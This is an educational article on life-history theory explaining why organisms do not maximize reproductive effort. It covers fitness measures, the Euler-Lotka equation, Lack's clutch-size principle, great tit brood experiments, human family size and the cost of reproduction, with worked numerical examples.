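# Life-history theory and why evolved organisms do not maximize reproductive effort

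## What does natural selection maximize, if not the number of offspring?

Life-history theory is the part of evolutionary biology that deals with how organisms spread growth, survival and reproduction over their lives. To biologists, a life history is a schedule of the chance of surviving to each age and the number of offspring produced at each age. Hutchings (2021), in *A Primer of Life Histories*, dates the modern subject to 1930, when the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher combined life insurers' survival tables with a matching table of births to calculate how fast a heritable type would multiply. Fisher also asked under what circumstances an organism would benefit from diverting a larger or smaller share of its resources to reproduction.

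Few organisms start breeding as soon as they can and put all their resources into it. An oak grows for decades before it bears many acorns, many seabirds reach full size years before they first nest, and even a breeding animal uses much of its food to maintain its own body. This is puzzling because a heritable type that leaves more descendants becomes more common, so selection might seem to favor breeding as early and as much as possible.

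Fitness is the long-run rate at which a heritable type multiplies relative to its rivals. Reproductive effort is the share of its available resources that an organism devotes to reproduction in a given period. This includes courtship, migration to breeding grounds and care of the young, as well as producing eggs or seeds. Two traits trade off when raising one lowers the other, usually because both draw on the same resources, as when an animal needs the same food to make eggs and muscle.

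Organisms also differ in how they spread their reproductive effort over time. Most Pacific salmon spawn once and die, a pattern that the ecologist LaMont Cole named semelparity in 1954. Oaks and songbirds breed repeatedly, which Cole called iteroparity. Semelparous organisms come about as close as any to putting everything into offspring, but even salmon typically grow for years before they spawn.

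### An organism with no trade-offs

Biologists use the term "Darwinian demon" for an imaginary organism that breeds as soon as it exists, produces unlimited offspring and never dies. If such a variant could arise, its descendants would displace all other organisms, leaving only one life history. An "ideal" life history would maximize both survival and the rate of reproduction, but Edward and Chapman (2011) explain that organisms can't achieve this because reproducing tends to lower later survival or later reproduction. Biologists call this loss the cost of reproduction.

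The demon shows that limits must exist, but not which limits matter or how tight they are. Trade-offs explain an oak's long youth only if someone can specify how much growth or survival the tree would lose by producing acorns early, and then work out whether waiting increases its fitness.

### From a life table to a growth rate

That calculation starts from a life table, which has one row for each age and two essential columns. The first, lₓ, is the share of newborns still alive at age x. The second, bₓ, is the number of offspring an individual produces at age x. Hutchings compiles such a table for the black-capped chickadee, a small North American songbird. Of 1,000 young, 190 reach age one, 140 reach two, and 90 reach three, falling to 20 at age six and none at seven. Each surviving bird produces six offspring a year.

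Multiplying the two columns gives the offspring that a newborn can expect to produce at each age, with the risk of dying first already included. For the chickadee at age one this is 0.19 × 6, or 1.14. The sum over all ages is 3.24, the expected number of lifetime offspring, which biologists write R₀. (In species with two sexes they often count only daughters, so that a value of one means exact replacement.)

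Lifetime offspring has no time in it. A type that produces three young at age one has the same R₀ as a type that produces three at age ten, yet the first will have gone through ten generations before the second completes one. To bring time in, biologists calculate the growth multiplier, λ, the factor by which a type's numbers change per year. Its natural logarithm is the growth rate, r. Both come out of the Euler-Lotka equation:

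1 = Σ lₓ bₓ / λˣ

Σ means "add up over all ages", and lₓbₓ is the expected number of offspring at age x. Dividing by λˣ, which is the same as multiplying by e⁻ʳˣ, reduces the value of later offspring, much as a bank discounts a payment due in x years.

The 1 on the left comes from counting this year's newborns by the age of their parents. Parents aged x are the survivors of the newborns of x years ago, so they contribute the number of newborns x years ago times lₓ times bₓ. In a population growing steadily by a factor λ each year, the number of newborns x years ago was this year's number divided by λˣ. Substituting this and adding up the contributions from all ages gives this year's newborns, and dividing both sides by that number leaves 1 on the left.

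Usually λ can be found only by trial and error, trying values until the right side equals one. For the chickadee table, Hutchings gets r = 0.61, or growth of 84 percent a year. No real population could grow that fast for long, so the figure is best read as an illustration of the method. A common shortcut, which divides the logarithm of lifetime offspring by the average age of the parents, gives an r of only 0.49.

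Now take two invented types. In both, half of the animals alive in one year survive to the next.

| Age | Share alive (lₓ) | Births, early type | Births, late type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 16 |
| Lifetime offspring (R₀) | | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Growth multiplier (λ) | | 2.00 | 1.52 |

For the early type, the equation is 1 = 1.5/λ + 1/λ², and λ = 2 solves it exactly, since 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. For the late type, it is 1 = 1/λ² + 2/λ³, and the solution is about 1.52. The late type has a fifth more lifetime offspring, but its population grows more slowly because the young of the early type are already breeding while those of the late type are still maturing. Once the mix of ages has settled, the early population grows about a thousandfold in ten years and the late population about 66-fold.

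Maturing as early as possible is not always best. Hutchings simulates an animal that keeps growing throughout life and can mature at two, three, four or five years. Individuals that mature sooner put less into growth and so produce fewer young at any later age.

| Age at maturity | Lifetime offspring (R₀) | Growth rate (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.664 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.552 |

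Selection favors maturing at age two over maturing at five, even though maturing at two yields half as many lifetime offspring. But it favors maturing at three over maturing at two, because the extra year of growth triples the number of births at every later age. Maturing at three and maturing at four yield the same number of lifetime offspring, and selection favors three because reproduction starts sooner.

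### Births, lifetime offspring and growth rate

Each of these counts is the right measure in some cases. The number of births in a season is enough when the competing types are otherwise alike, such as two strains of an annual plant that flower and die on the same dates and differ only in how many equally good seeds they set. If survival or timing also differs, births alone can mislead.

*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, by Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, gives a case that clearly shows the difference between lifetime offspring and growth rate. If individuals give birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and die at a rate of 0.1, they live ten units on average and leave two offspring each (0.2/0.1), while the type grows at a rate of 0.1 (0.2 − 0.1). If both rates double, each individual still leaves two offspring, but the type grows twice as fast. If instead the young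 take ten units on average to mature, and none die before then, lifetime offspring stays at two, but growth falls to about 0.04 by the formula in the same paper.

Growth rate is therefore the measure to use when a population is expanding, as when it recovers from a disaster, and whenever we want to know how common a type will be by a certain date. Lifetime offspring matters for whether a new mutation survives its first few generations, when a few accidental deaths can wipe it out. Smith and colleagues note that in a steady population with ordinary random variation in family size, a mutation that raises lifetime offspring from 1 to 1 + s avoids being lost by chance with a probability of roughly 2s, so a 5 percent advantage gives it about a one in ten chance.

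Lifetime offspring can also decide the outcome in a population that has stopped growing. Suppose that, in both invented types, crowding kills 60 percent of the young that would otherwise have reached age one. The early type's lifetime offspring falls from 2.5 to 1, so it only replaces itself. The late type's falls from 3 to 1.2, and the Euler-Lotka equation gives it growth of about 7 percent a year. The late type now spreads at the early type's expense, because early births have no special advantage without population growth. Hutchings's simulated animal shifts in the same direction in a version where breeding also lowers survival. An extra 50 percent mortality in each of the first two years makes maturing at four as good as maturing at three, and an extra 70 percent makes five the best age.

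So which of two life histories grows faster can depend on the environment, and a growth rate means little unless the environment is specified. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, defined fitness as the long-run growth rate of a rare type in the environment that the established population has created. Most theorists now start from this definition. The rare type can invade if its growth rate is positive and dies out if it is negative. The established type's own long-run growth rate is zero, since no population grows forever. The definition also covers fluctuating conditions, where the growth rate becomes an average over good and bad years.

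### When waiting pays

The invented tables assumed that animals that wait have more young later. To examine how much depends on this, Taylor and Prum, in *Developmental Axioms in Life History Evolution*, applied the Euler-Lotka equation under a series of assumptions, starting with the most minimal.

If yearly births and yearly survival are the same at every age, selection always favors breeding at once. This is true even of long-lived organisms, so a long life does not by itself explain a late start. Adding a cost of reproduction does not change the result, because an animal that waits will incur the same cost eventually, gains nothing in the meantime and may die before it breeds. (The exception is a shrinking population, where an immortal type that never bred would outlast types that bred and dwindled.) The result also holds if fertility rises with age regardless of what the animal does,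 because early breeders get the same improvement.

Selection begins to favor waiting when breeding interferes with the improvement. In one version, fertility rises with age but breeding lowers survival, so an early breeder is less likely to reach its most fertile years. In another, breeding stops growth, so an animal that begins breeding while small remains small. Taylor and Prum quote the evolutionary biologist George Williams, who wrote in 1966 that a longer juvenile phase is always "a price paid for some more important development".

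These results are deduced from a model that assumes constant conditions, no crowding and a stable mix of ages, so they cannot show how often real organisms meet the requirements. Taylor and Prum argue that the theory makes no universal predictions about age at first breeding, because its predictions depend mostly on assumptions about growth, and growth itself evolves. Insects that stop growing at metamorphosis, for example, face different trade-offs from fish that grow all their lives. That argument seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer from the theory without knowing the organism. The case against a general rule of "breed as early as possible" still holds.

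### What an animal is worth at each age

The calculations so far compare whole lives. To work out how much an animal part-way through its life should put into this season's young, biologists use another of Fisher's ideas, reproductive value. This is the number of offspring that an individual of a given age can expect from that age on, weighted by their contribution to the future population. In a growing population, an offspring born next year counts for less than one born now, by a factor of 1/λ.

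A two-year-old of the late type has four young this season and an even chance of living to three and producing sixteen more. That is eight more on average, and dividing by 1.52 for the year's delay leaves 5.26. This is its residual reproductive value, the offspring a parent can still expect after the present breeding attempt, weighted by their contribution to the future population. Adding the four current young gives a reproductive value of 9.26. A one-year-old of the early type has three young now and a residual value of only one.

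Reproductive value is connected to the population's growth rate. Grafen, in *Biological fitness and the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, defines an individual's fitness as the proportional rate at which its contribution to the population increases, and proves that average fitness is the same in every age class and equals the population's growth rate. For choices made at a particular age, *Selection for Optimal Life Histories* makes the connection by stating that the best life history maximizes, at each age, the sum of present births and expected future contributions. Hutchings cautions that reproductive value is useful for comparing ages within one population, but that its values can't be compared between populations.

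### Highest fitness and highest effort

Selection favours the type with the highest fitness. This is nearly true by definition, but it holds only if the difference between the types is heritable, the population is large enough for chance not to swamp selection, and the growth rates are those in the environment where the types compete. It does not follow that evolution keeps increasing some fixed quantity. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz write that "there is no general sense in which evolution 'maximizes fitness'", because each successful type changes the conditions for the next. In a stable population limited by one food, for example, a mutant that can persist on less food can always invade. After a series of such invasions, food is scarcer and the population's growth rate is zero, as it was at the start.

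Natural selection does sometimes maximize a simple quantity. *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* (Mylius and Diekmann, 1995) gives three conditions under which the life history that no rival can displace also maximizes a simple function. Which function it maximizes depends on how crowding acts. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) works out when any such quantity exists, and when it is simply the growth rate or the lifetime number of offspring.

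Selection usually does not favour the highest reproductive effort. Suppose a two-year-old of the late type could work harder and raise five offspring this season instead of four, but doing so would lower its chance of reaching age three from 50 to 40 percent. Its residual value would fall by a fifth, or 1.05, which is slightly more than the extra offspring is worth. A type that made this exchange would grow by a factor of 1.518 a year instead of 1.521. The difference is small, but over enough generations in a large population, the harder-working type would lose.

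Selection can favor maximal effort. A two-year-old that puts everything into one brood and dies gives up the whole 5.26 in future reproduction. Selection favors this only if the single brood contains more than 9.26 young on average, well over twice the four that a restrained parent raises. The type that breeds once and dies therefore takes over if all-out effort yields ten young, but not if it yields nine.

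## Why do birds lay fewer eggs than they could?

Even a parent that will never breed again can have too many young at once, because the young must share the food it brings. Biologists first worked this out for birds, whose eggs are easy to count and whose chicks are easy to move between nests. The great tit, a common songbird of European and Asian woods, usually lays one clutch a year of five to twelve eggs, so most females lay fewer eggs than the species can produce.

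### Lack's principle

In 1944 the ornithologist Reginald Moreau showed that birds lay larger clutches at high latitudes than in the tropics. David Lack, a British ornithologist, offered an explanation in 1947 and developed it in a 1954 book. He claimed that clutch size depends on "the average maximum number of young for which the parents can find enough food" (quoted in Ricklefs, 2000, *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*). Summer days are longer at high latitudes, so parents there have more hours to collect food and can raise more chicks.

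Lack's principle, as biologists now call it, relies on selection among individuals. If clutch size is heritable, the birds that raise the most surviving young pass on their clutch size to the most offspring. A female that lays too few eggs raises fewer chicks than she could feed, while one that lays too many spreads the food so thinly that fewer chicks survive in total than from a smaller clutch.

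Suppose each chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − 0.07n, so that each extra chick lowers every chick's chance of survival by seven percentage points.

| Chicks in the brood | Chance that each survives | Expected fledglings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 3.48 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 3.57 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 1.92 |

An eighth chick has a 44 percent chance of surviving, so it adds 0.44 expected fledglings. But it also lowers the survival chance of each of the other seven by 7 percentage points, a loss of 0.49, so the parent raises slightly fewer fledglings on average. The seventh chick adds 0.51 and lowers the expected number surviving among the other six by only 0.42, so it increases the total. For n chicks, the expected number of fledglings is n − 0.07n². The slope is 1 − 0.14n, which reaches zero just above n = 7.

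At the most productive clutch size, about half the chicks die. A chick would have its best chance of surviving, 93 percent, if it were alone in the nest, but its parent would then raise fewer than one chick on average.

Godfray, Partridge and Harvey point out in *Clutch Size* (1991) that the principle strictly holds only when the most productive brood also gives the parent the most surviving young over its lifetime. That is true of animals that breed once and of those that rarely get the chance to breed. An insect with few eggs but plenty of places to lay them does better by spreading them out. With the same survival figures, seven eggs in one place yield 3.57 survivors, while seven eggs in seven places yield 6.51. Godfray and colleagues report that the few experiments on invertebrates found clutches well below the most productive size.

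### Restraint for the good of the population

Many biologists in the 1940s explained clutch size by the needs of the population. Species with high adult death rates tend to lay more eggs, and a widely read 1949 ecology textbook attributed this to natural selection among whole populations. Alexander Skutch, who had observed tropical birds closely, argued that tropical parents raise few young because few adults die each year and need replacing. He thought a population that produced a surplus would be at a disadvantage against competing species.

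Lack replied that birds raise as many young as they can, which is often more than they need to replace the adults that die. Gray herons, for example, recovered their numbers quickly after a severe winter. That would be hard to explain if herons normally laid only enough eggs for replacement.

The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards popularized the population view with a 1962 book. The evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith summarized the book's argument in a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*: animals use displays that reveal how crowded the population is, and they breed less when it is dense, which spares the species from famine. Wynne-Edwards knew that less prudent individuals could undermine this restraint from within the group. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 4*, he thought that selection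 between groups was easily strong enough to overcome that problem.

The brood figures above show how much it would have to overcome. Suppose that restrained birds raise four chicks although they could raise seven, and that this restraint is heritable. For simplicity, assume also that adults breed once and that the young of both types die at the same rate after fledging. The seven-chick type multiplies 1.24 times as fast as the restrained type in each generation (3.57/2.88). If it starts as one bird in a hundred, it makes up about 43 percent of the population after 20 generations and 98 percent after 40. Famine does not prevent this, because hunger kills the young of both types alike.

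Restraint could still spread if groups of prolific birds starved and restrained groups took over their land, but this would have to happen faster than prolific birds spread within groups. Maynard Smith modeled these two processes and found that selection between groups can outweigh selection within them only if the members of each group are genetically very similar and the groups differ from one another. In the model, this meant that a single pregnant female had to found each group. A bird population that takes in unrelated immigrants does not stay so uniform, and one prolific immigrant is enough to start the spread of prolific birds within it.

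By 1966, most biologists had agreed to explain life histories by selection on individuals (Ricklefs 2000, *Density Dependence, Evolutionary Optimization, and the Diversification of Avian Life Histories*). They didn't rule out selection among groups altogether, and later theory allows for it wherever groups differ heritably in fitness. But group selection is a poor explanation of small clutches because it requires such demanding conditions.

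The correlation between large clutches and high death rates is not evidence that birds adjust their breeding for the population's benefit, because either of two other processes would produce it. Lack thought that large clutches lead to more deaths because the young birds become crowded. Philip Ashmole suggested in 1963 that high death rates instead lead to large clutches, because when many adults die, each survivor has more food and can feed a larger brood.

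Lack had more trouble explaining Skutch's observations of feeding. Parents did not search for food all day, and they brought more when the chicks demanded more. Ricklefs notes that such evidence has kept accumulating, although biologists often ignored it because it was associated with a discredited theory. But a parent that holds back need not be doing so for the good of the population. Moreau had already suggested in 1944 that slightly larger broods might shorten the parents' lives so much that they raised fewer young in total.

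### Moving chicks between nests

Comparing the number of survivors from small and large natural broods is a poor test of Lack's principle, since birds that lay more eggs may also be healthier or have better territories. Lack therefore moved newly hatched chicks between nests, making some broods larger and others smaller. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) explain in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* that, if the principle is right, broods left alone should yield more surviving young on average than either enlarged or reduced ones.

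Much of the evidence comes from the great tits of Wytham Wood, near Oxford, which researchers have monitored since 1947. The birds nest in boxes, where researchers can count the eggs, weigh the chicks and put a numbered ring on each chick. A chick that reappears as a breeding adult in a later year counts as a recruit. Some survivors settle outside the wood and are not counted, but most great tits breed close to where they hatched.

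*Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment* (Boyce and Perrins, 1987) analyzed 24 years of records from Wytham, covering 4,489 clutches, 603 of which researchers had manipulated. The average clutch had 8.53 eggs, but the most productive size was 12. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the typical female lays three or four eggs too few.

Pettifor and colleagues (2001) came to a different conclusion in *The individual optimization of fitness*. They studied 1,392 great tit nests over ten years and changed the brood size in 575 of them. They grouped the nests by comparing the number of chicks that lived long enough to be ringed with the number of eggs the female had laid.

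| Chicks ringed, compared with eggs laid | Nests | Average young fledged |
|---|---|---|
| At least two more | 167 | 10.96 |
| Within one either way | 646 | 8.68 |
| At least two fewer | 579 | 5.68 |

Parents could evidently raise more chicks to fledging than the number of eggs they had laid. But the number of recruits peaked when broods were only 0.42 chicks larger than the original clutch, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Enlarged broods did not produce significantly more recruits than broods of about the original size in any year.

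Hatching failures could have biased the comparison. A nest where several eggs failed to hatch would count as a reduced brood even if nobody had touched it, so weak parents might have made small broods look unproductive. When Pettifor and colleagues repeated the analysis without those nests, the peak barely moved, to 0.44.

Godfray and colleagues reviewed experiments on many bird species and concluded that the usual clutch is either the most productive size or a little smaller. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, writing 25 years later, describe more mixed results, with enlarged broods doing best in some experiments and reduced broods in others.

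Experiments that add chicks to nests probably understate the disadvantages of large broods. Parents that receive extra chicks have not had to produce or incubate the extra eggs. Nest boxes also shelter chicks from many predators and parasites. Laying more eggs also takes time, and parents given chicks after hatching avoid that delay. Perrins and McCleery (1989), in *Laying Dates and Clutch Size in the Great Tit*, used 40 years of observations to show that breeding success falls as the season goes on, in some years very steeply. A female that adds eggs to her clutch therefore hatches her brood later, which lowers her breeding success.

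### Lighter chicks and noisier nests

Lack measured success by the number of young that left the nest, though he recognized that poorly fed chicks might die later. Pettifor and colleagues found that chicks in enlarged broods were lighter on average than those in ordinary broods, and chicks in reduced broods were heavier. This is a trade-off between the number of offspring and their quality, meaning their prospects of surviving and breeding. A modest drop in quality is enough to cancel the benefit of a larger brood. If each fledgling is about a fifth less likely to join the breeding population, 10.96 fledglings yield no more recruits than 8.68.

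Even the number of offspring that survive to breed may be an incomplete measure of a brood's success, since those offspring may breed poorly. Gillespie and colleagues (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, warn that researchers can misjudge the benefit of a large brood if they lack information on the offspring's lifetime reproductive success. They suggest that this may be one reason common clutch sizes are so often smaller than the calculated optimum.

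A chick's weight seems to matter more in some years than in others. In *Ecological harshness mediates reproductive trade-offs in a great tit population*, Bliard, Martin and colleagues used records from Wytham for 1961 to 2018, covering 7,287 broods and 53,753 chicks. The relationship between brood size and chick weight changed little from year to year. Mothers with heavier chicks had more recruits only when conditions were harsh. The researchers studied correlations among mothers and did not move chicks between broods, so differences between the mothers may account for some of the pattern.

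Predation, like food shortage, can make a large brood less productive. Skutch suggested that more chicks, and more feeding visits by their parents, would help predators find the nest. Lack accepted that any cause of death that becomes more common in larger broods would favor smaller clutches, and proposed comparing losses from broods of different sizes. Godfray and colleagues cite later comparisons among songbirds of the Americas that support Skutch's idea. The extra risk may come from noise, or from chicks in large broods staying longer in the nest.

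Some birds, by contrast, lay more eggs than they will raise. Whooping cranes lay two eggs and almost always rear one chick, and Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye (1988), in *Average Clutch Size*, describe the second egg as insurance against accidents and predators. Several eagles do the same. Up to a tenth of their eggs are infertile, and where both hatch, the larger chick soon kills the smaller. Producing an egg presumably takes these parents far less effort than raising a fledgling, so a spare is worth laying even though it will usually be wasted.

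### A best number for each pair

Parents differ in health, skill and how much food they have nearby, so the most productive clutch size may not be the same for the whole population. Biologists call such differences individual quality when they allow some animals both to breed more and to survive better than others. Göran Högstedt argued in 1980, from work on magpies, that the best clutch size depends on the territory, so the average clutch is best only for a pair on an average territory. In 1988 Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery extended the idea to great tits, hypothesizing that each bird does best with the number of eggs it lays, whether that is six or eleven.

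Suppose that each extra chick lowers the brood's survival rate by ten percentage points on a poor territory, seven on an average one and five on a rich one.

| Territory | Fledglings from 5 chicks | From 7 chicks | From 10 chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.50 | 2.10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.57 | 3.00 |
| Rich | 3.75 | 4.55 | 5.00 |

If every pair lays its own best number, natural broods of five, seven and ten yield 2.5, 3.57 and 5 fledglings. A pair on a poor territory would lose all its chicks if it tried to raise ten, but comparing these nests would wrongly suggest that ten is best for every pair and that most birds lay too few. Most of the clutches that Boyce and Perrins analyzed were natural, so this bias may explain part of the gap between 8.53 and 12.

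The hypothesis also helps explain why clutches need not keep growing over generations, even though clutch size is partly heritable and birds that lay more eggs than average usually leave more young. Those birds may leave more young because they are better fed or healthier, and chicks do not inherit their mother's good condition along with her genes.

A direct test is to give different pairs the same number of chicks. In the column for seven chicks, the pair on the rich territory still does best, although it is raising fewer than it would have chosen. Pettifor and colleagues found this pattern in their 2001 study. Among parents raising broods of the same size, those that had originally laid more eggs produced more recruits.

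Other biologists were not convinced. Nadav Nur had found no sign of individual adjustment in the same great tit data that Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery used in 1988. Godfray and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different statistical methods. In *Is clutch size individually optimized?* (1999), Tinbergen and Both took great tit nests that had hatched on the same date from clutches of different sizes, and made the broods the same size. They did not find that the birds did best with the number they had laid. Some experiments on other populations and species have found individual adjustment and others have not, so it looks common but far from universal.

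It is also hard to tell whether a bird lays fewer eggs because it expects to feed only a few chicks or because it lacks the resources to make more eggs. Birds that receive extra food often lay earlier and produce more eggs, which fits either explanation.

Birds can't control exactly how many eggs will hatch, so they might also lay fewer if having one chick too many is much worse than having one too few. In the first example above, the two errors are about equally bad, since six and eight chicks yield almost the same number of fledglings. Boyce and Perrins found only weak or contradictory support for this explanation in the Wytham data. They attributed the gap mainly to bad years, which harm large clutches most. Ehrlich and colleagues instead explained small clutches by the parent's own chances of surviving the next winter.

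### Family size among the Dogon

Anthropologists have asked whether competition among children limits human family size in the same way. The clearest evidence for this comes from the Dogon, millet farmers in Mali who did not use contraception and whose women most commonly had ten births. In 2002 Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie compared how many children Dogon women had borne with how many lived to age ten. *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People* (Strassmann 2011) reports that the number of survivors peaked at 4.1 for women with 10.5 births, so about six in ten of these women's children died before age ten.

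The peak was very flat. Women with ten or eleven births did not have significantly more surviving children than women with six, so the study can't be used to identify the best number precisely, and a wide range of family sizes would be close to it. Strassmann's later work gives more direct evidence that siblings compete. Dogon children aged about three to eight grew more slowly if they had more siblings by the same mother. In an earlier study that followed 176 children for eight years, each additional child in the extended family raised the odds of a child's death by 26 percent.

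Surveys across Africa found the same kind of effect, but a much smaller one. In *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012) analyzed 163,827 births in 27 countries, adjusting for the mothers' wealth, education and height. With each extra birth, the odds that any one of a mother's children would reach age five fell by 14 percent. On average 5.9 children survived for each one that died, so this lowers the survival rate only from about 86 percent to about 84 percent. For a mother of five, a sixth birth would then add about 0.84 of a surviving child and reduce the expected number of survivors among the other five by about 0.1.

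With a cost that small, more births nearly always mean more survivors. Lawson and colleagues calculated that the number of surviving children would peak at about 14 births for the tallest, richest and best educated women in Mali, and at about 19 for the shortest, poorest and least educated. National averages in their sample ranged from 3.3 to 7.3 births. Few families are as large as the predicted peaks, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is so wide that even a considerable error would not close it. The true cost may also be smaller than measured, because some parents may have another baby after losing one. In their 2016 review, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder knew of only one study in which women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births.

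Unlike the eggs in a clutch, human children are usually born one at a time. Most child deaths happen in the first few years, so older children are often past the greatest danger when a new sibling arrives. They can also work and look after younger siblings. Where infections cause most deaths, extra parental care may save few children.

Growing up in a large family can also put children at a disadvantage later, when they try to start families of their own. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia, where the government had redistributed land to some families but not others. Among families that still relied on inheritance, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. Siblings made little difference where the government had allocated the land. Even so, parents in societies with inherited wealth have more often responded by favoring one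 heir than by having fewer children.

Studies of countries where birth rates were already falling have not found the expected reproductive trade-off either. *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline*, which used birth records from Basel, Switzerland, found no evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and their quality. In Sweden, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson found that having a small family improved later generations' social and economic success but did not increase the number of children they had, as the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reported in 2012.

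Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think the mother's body is a more likely limit. Women who are undernourished, overworked or breastfeeding are less likely to conceive, which keeps births down before any competition between children begins. Conceiving less often probably also protects the mother's life, on which her existing children and any later ones depend.

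## How much should a parent spend on breeding now?

Lack's principle counts only the young from a single brood. If feeding seven chicks weakens a bird so much that it dies the following winter, it loses every chick it would have raised later. Moreau suspected something like this in 1944, but biologists took another two decades to turn the idea into a general rule.

In a 1966 paper, George Williams argued that selection favors the amount of effort that maximizes an animal's total reproductive value, which is the offspring of the present attempt plus its residual reproductive value (the offspring it can expect later). More effort now usually raises the first part and lowers the second. Ricklefs treats 1966 as the start of a new period in which biologists turned to the compromises that selection produces.

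The loss can arise inside the body, as when eggs use up nutrients the mother needs for repair. It can also come from outside, as when a parent that collects food all day is easier for a hawk to catch. Edward and Chapman call these intrinsic and ecological costs, and Williams's argument applies equally to both.

Suppose a bird hunts for ten hours a day and could hunt for eleven. The extra hour would help its chicks a little and slightly reduce the parent's chance of breeding again. If the chicks' gain outweighs the parent's loss, birds that hunt eleven hours will spread. The same comparison then applies to a twelfth hour. Each further hour usually adds less to the brood and puts the parent at more risk, so effort stops rising when another hour would gain as much in present offspring as it loses in future ones.

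### The best effort in a simple model

The simplest model has animals that mature in one year and then breed equally well at every age. E is reproductive effort, running from 0 (no breeding) to 1 (everything goes into breeding). A parent that makes effort E leaves b(E) offspring that survive to breed next year, and has a chance s(E) of surviving to breed next year itself. Each breeder this year therefore accounts for b new breeders and s old ones next year:

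λ = b(E) + s(E)

The Euler-Lotka equation gives the same answer. In this model, a surviving parent contributes as much to the future population as one surviving offspring, so we can add the two. The growth multiplier peaks where a small increase in E raises b by as much as it lowers s.

For example, if b = 1.2√E and s = 0.8(1 − E²), then as effort rises, the number of offspring increases quickly at first and more slowly later, while survival barely falls at first and then drops steeply.

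| Effort (E) | Surviving offspring (b) | Parent's survival (s) | Growth multiplier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

At an effort of 0.25, raising effort by 0.01 adds 0.012 offspring and lowers the parent's survival by 0.004, so the increase is worth making. At 0.75, the same increase adds 0.007 offspring and lowers survival by 0.012. The gain and loss are equal when 0.6/√E = 1.6E, at an effort (E) of about 0.52.

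A parent at full effort has 39 percent more surviving offspring each year than a parent with an effort of 0.52, but its type multiplies by only 1.2 a year, while the more restrained type multiplies by about 1.45. If the two types start out equally common, the restrained type is about 43 times as common after 20 years. Too much restraint is also a disadvantage, because a type with an effort of 0.25 that starts out as common as the best type is only about a quarter as common after the same period.

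The top of the curve is fairly flat, so any effort between 0.4 and 0.65 gives a λ within about 1.5 percent of the maximum. Selection can still act on a difference that small in a large population, but it would be very hard to detect in a field study, so biologists can rarely check whether animals make exactly the best effort.

The model also leaves out genes. It assumes that if a better strategy exists, some heritable variant will come close to it, so we only need to find the strategy with the highest fitness. Alan Grafen called this assumption the phenotypic gambit, according to the University of Utah's *Models in Evolutionary Ecology*. It can fail if the genes that affect effort also affect something else, so that selection can't improve one trait without harming another.

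### Lack's clutch with the parent's survival included

In 1974 Eric Charnov and John Krebs applied Williams's argument to clutch size. In the earlier example of Lack's principle, the number of fledglings was n − 0.07n² for a brood of n chicks, and seven chicks gave the most. Now suppose that one fledgling in five returns to breed, and that a parent's chance of surviving to the next season is 0.6 − 0.03n, so that each chick lowers it by three percentage points. (For simplicity, the example treats each bird as if it bred alone.)

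| Chicks in the brood | Fledglings | Fledglings that return to breed | Parent's survival | Total (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.25 | 0.650 | 0.45 | 1.100 |
| 6 | 3.48 | 0.696 | 0.42 | 1.116 |
| 7 | 3.57 | 0.714 | 0.39 | 1.104 |
| 8 | 3.52 | 0.704 | 0.36 | 1.064 |

The seventh chick adds only 0.018 returning young and lowers the parent's survival by 0.03, so the best brood falls from seven, the most productive size, to six. The last chick before the peak adds so little that a small loss to the parent can outweigh it. Any harm to the parent from raising more chicks favors a smaller brood.

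The reduction in the best brood size depends on how much each chick lowers the parent's survival. If each chick lowered it by just one percentage point, seven would still be best. Bringing the best brood down to five would take a drop of about five points per chick, and then a parent of twelve would be certain to die. The argument can therefore easily account for clutches slightly below the most productive size, but it can account for a large gap only if each chick greatly lowers the parent's survival.

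The best brood size also depends on how many of the young survive. If only one fledgling in ten returned to breed, the original drop of three points in the parent's survival per chick would be enough to make five the best brood, because each fledgling would be worth half as much to the parent as before, while the parent's own survival would be worth the same.

### Long-lived birds and aging parents

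The less likely an animal is to die between breeding seasons, the more it has to lose by working too hard. In the first model, a parent that made no effort at all had a survival of 0.8. Changing that figure changes the best effort:

| Yearly survival without breeding | Best effort |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 or less | 1 |

In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, Williams looked for this pattern in birds. Large seabirds and birds of prey, whose adults have low death rates, seem to put the least effort into breeding. They often skip a nesting season, have very few young, lay eggs that are small for their body size and may not replace an egg they lose. Small birds and ground-living birds more often have elaborate courtship, and they lay relatively many large eggs and usually replace any they lose.

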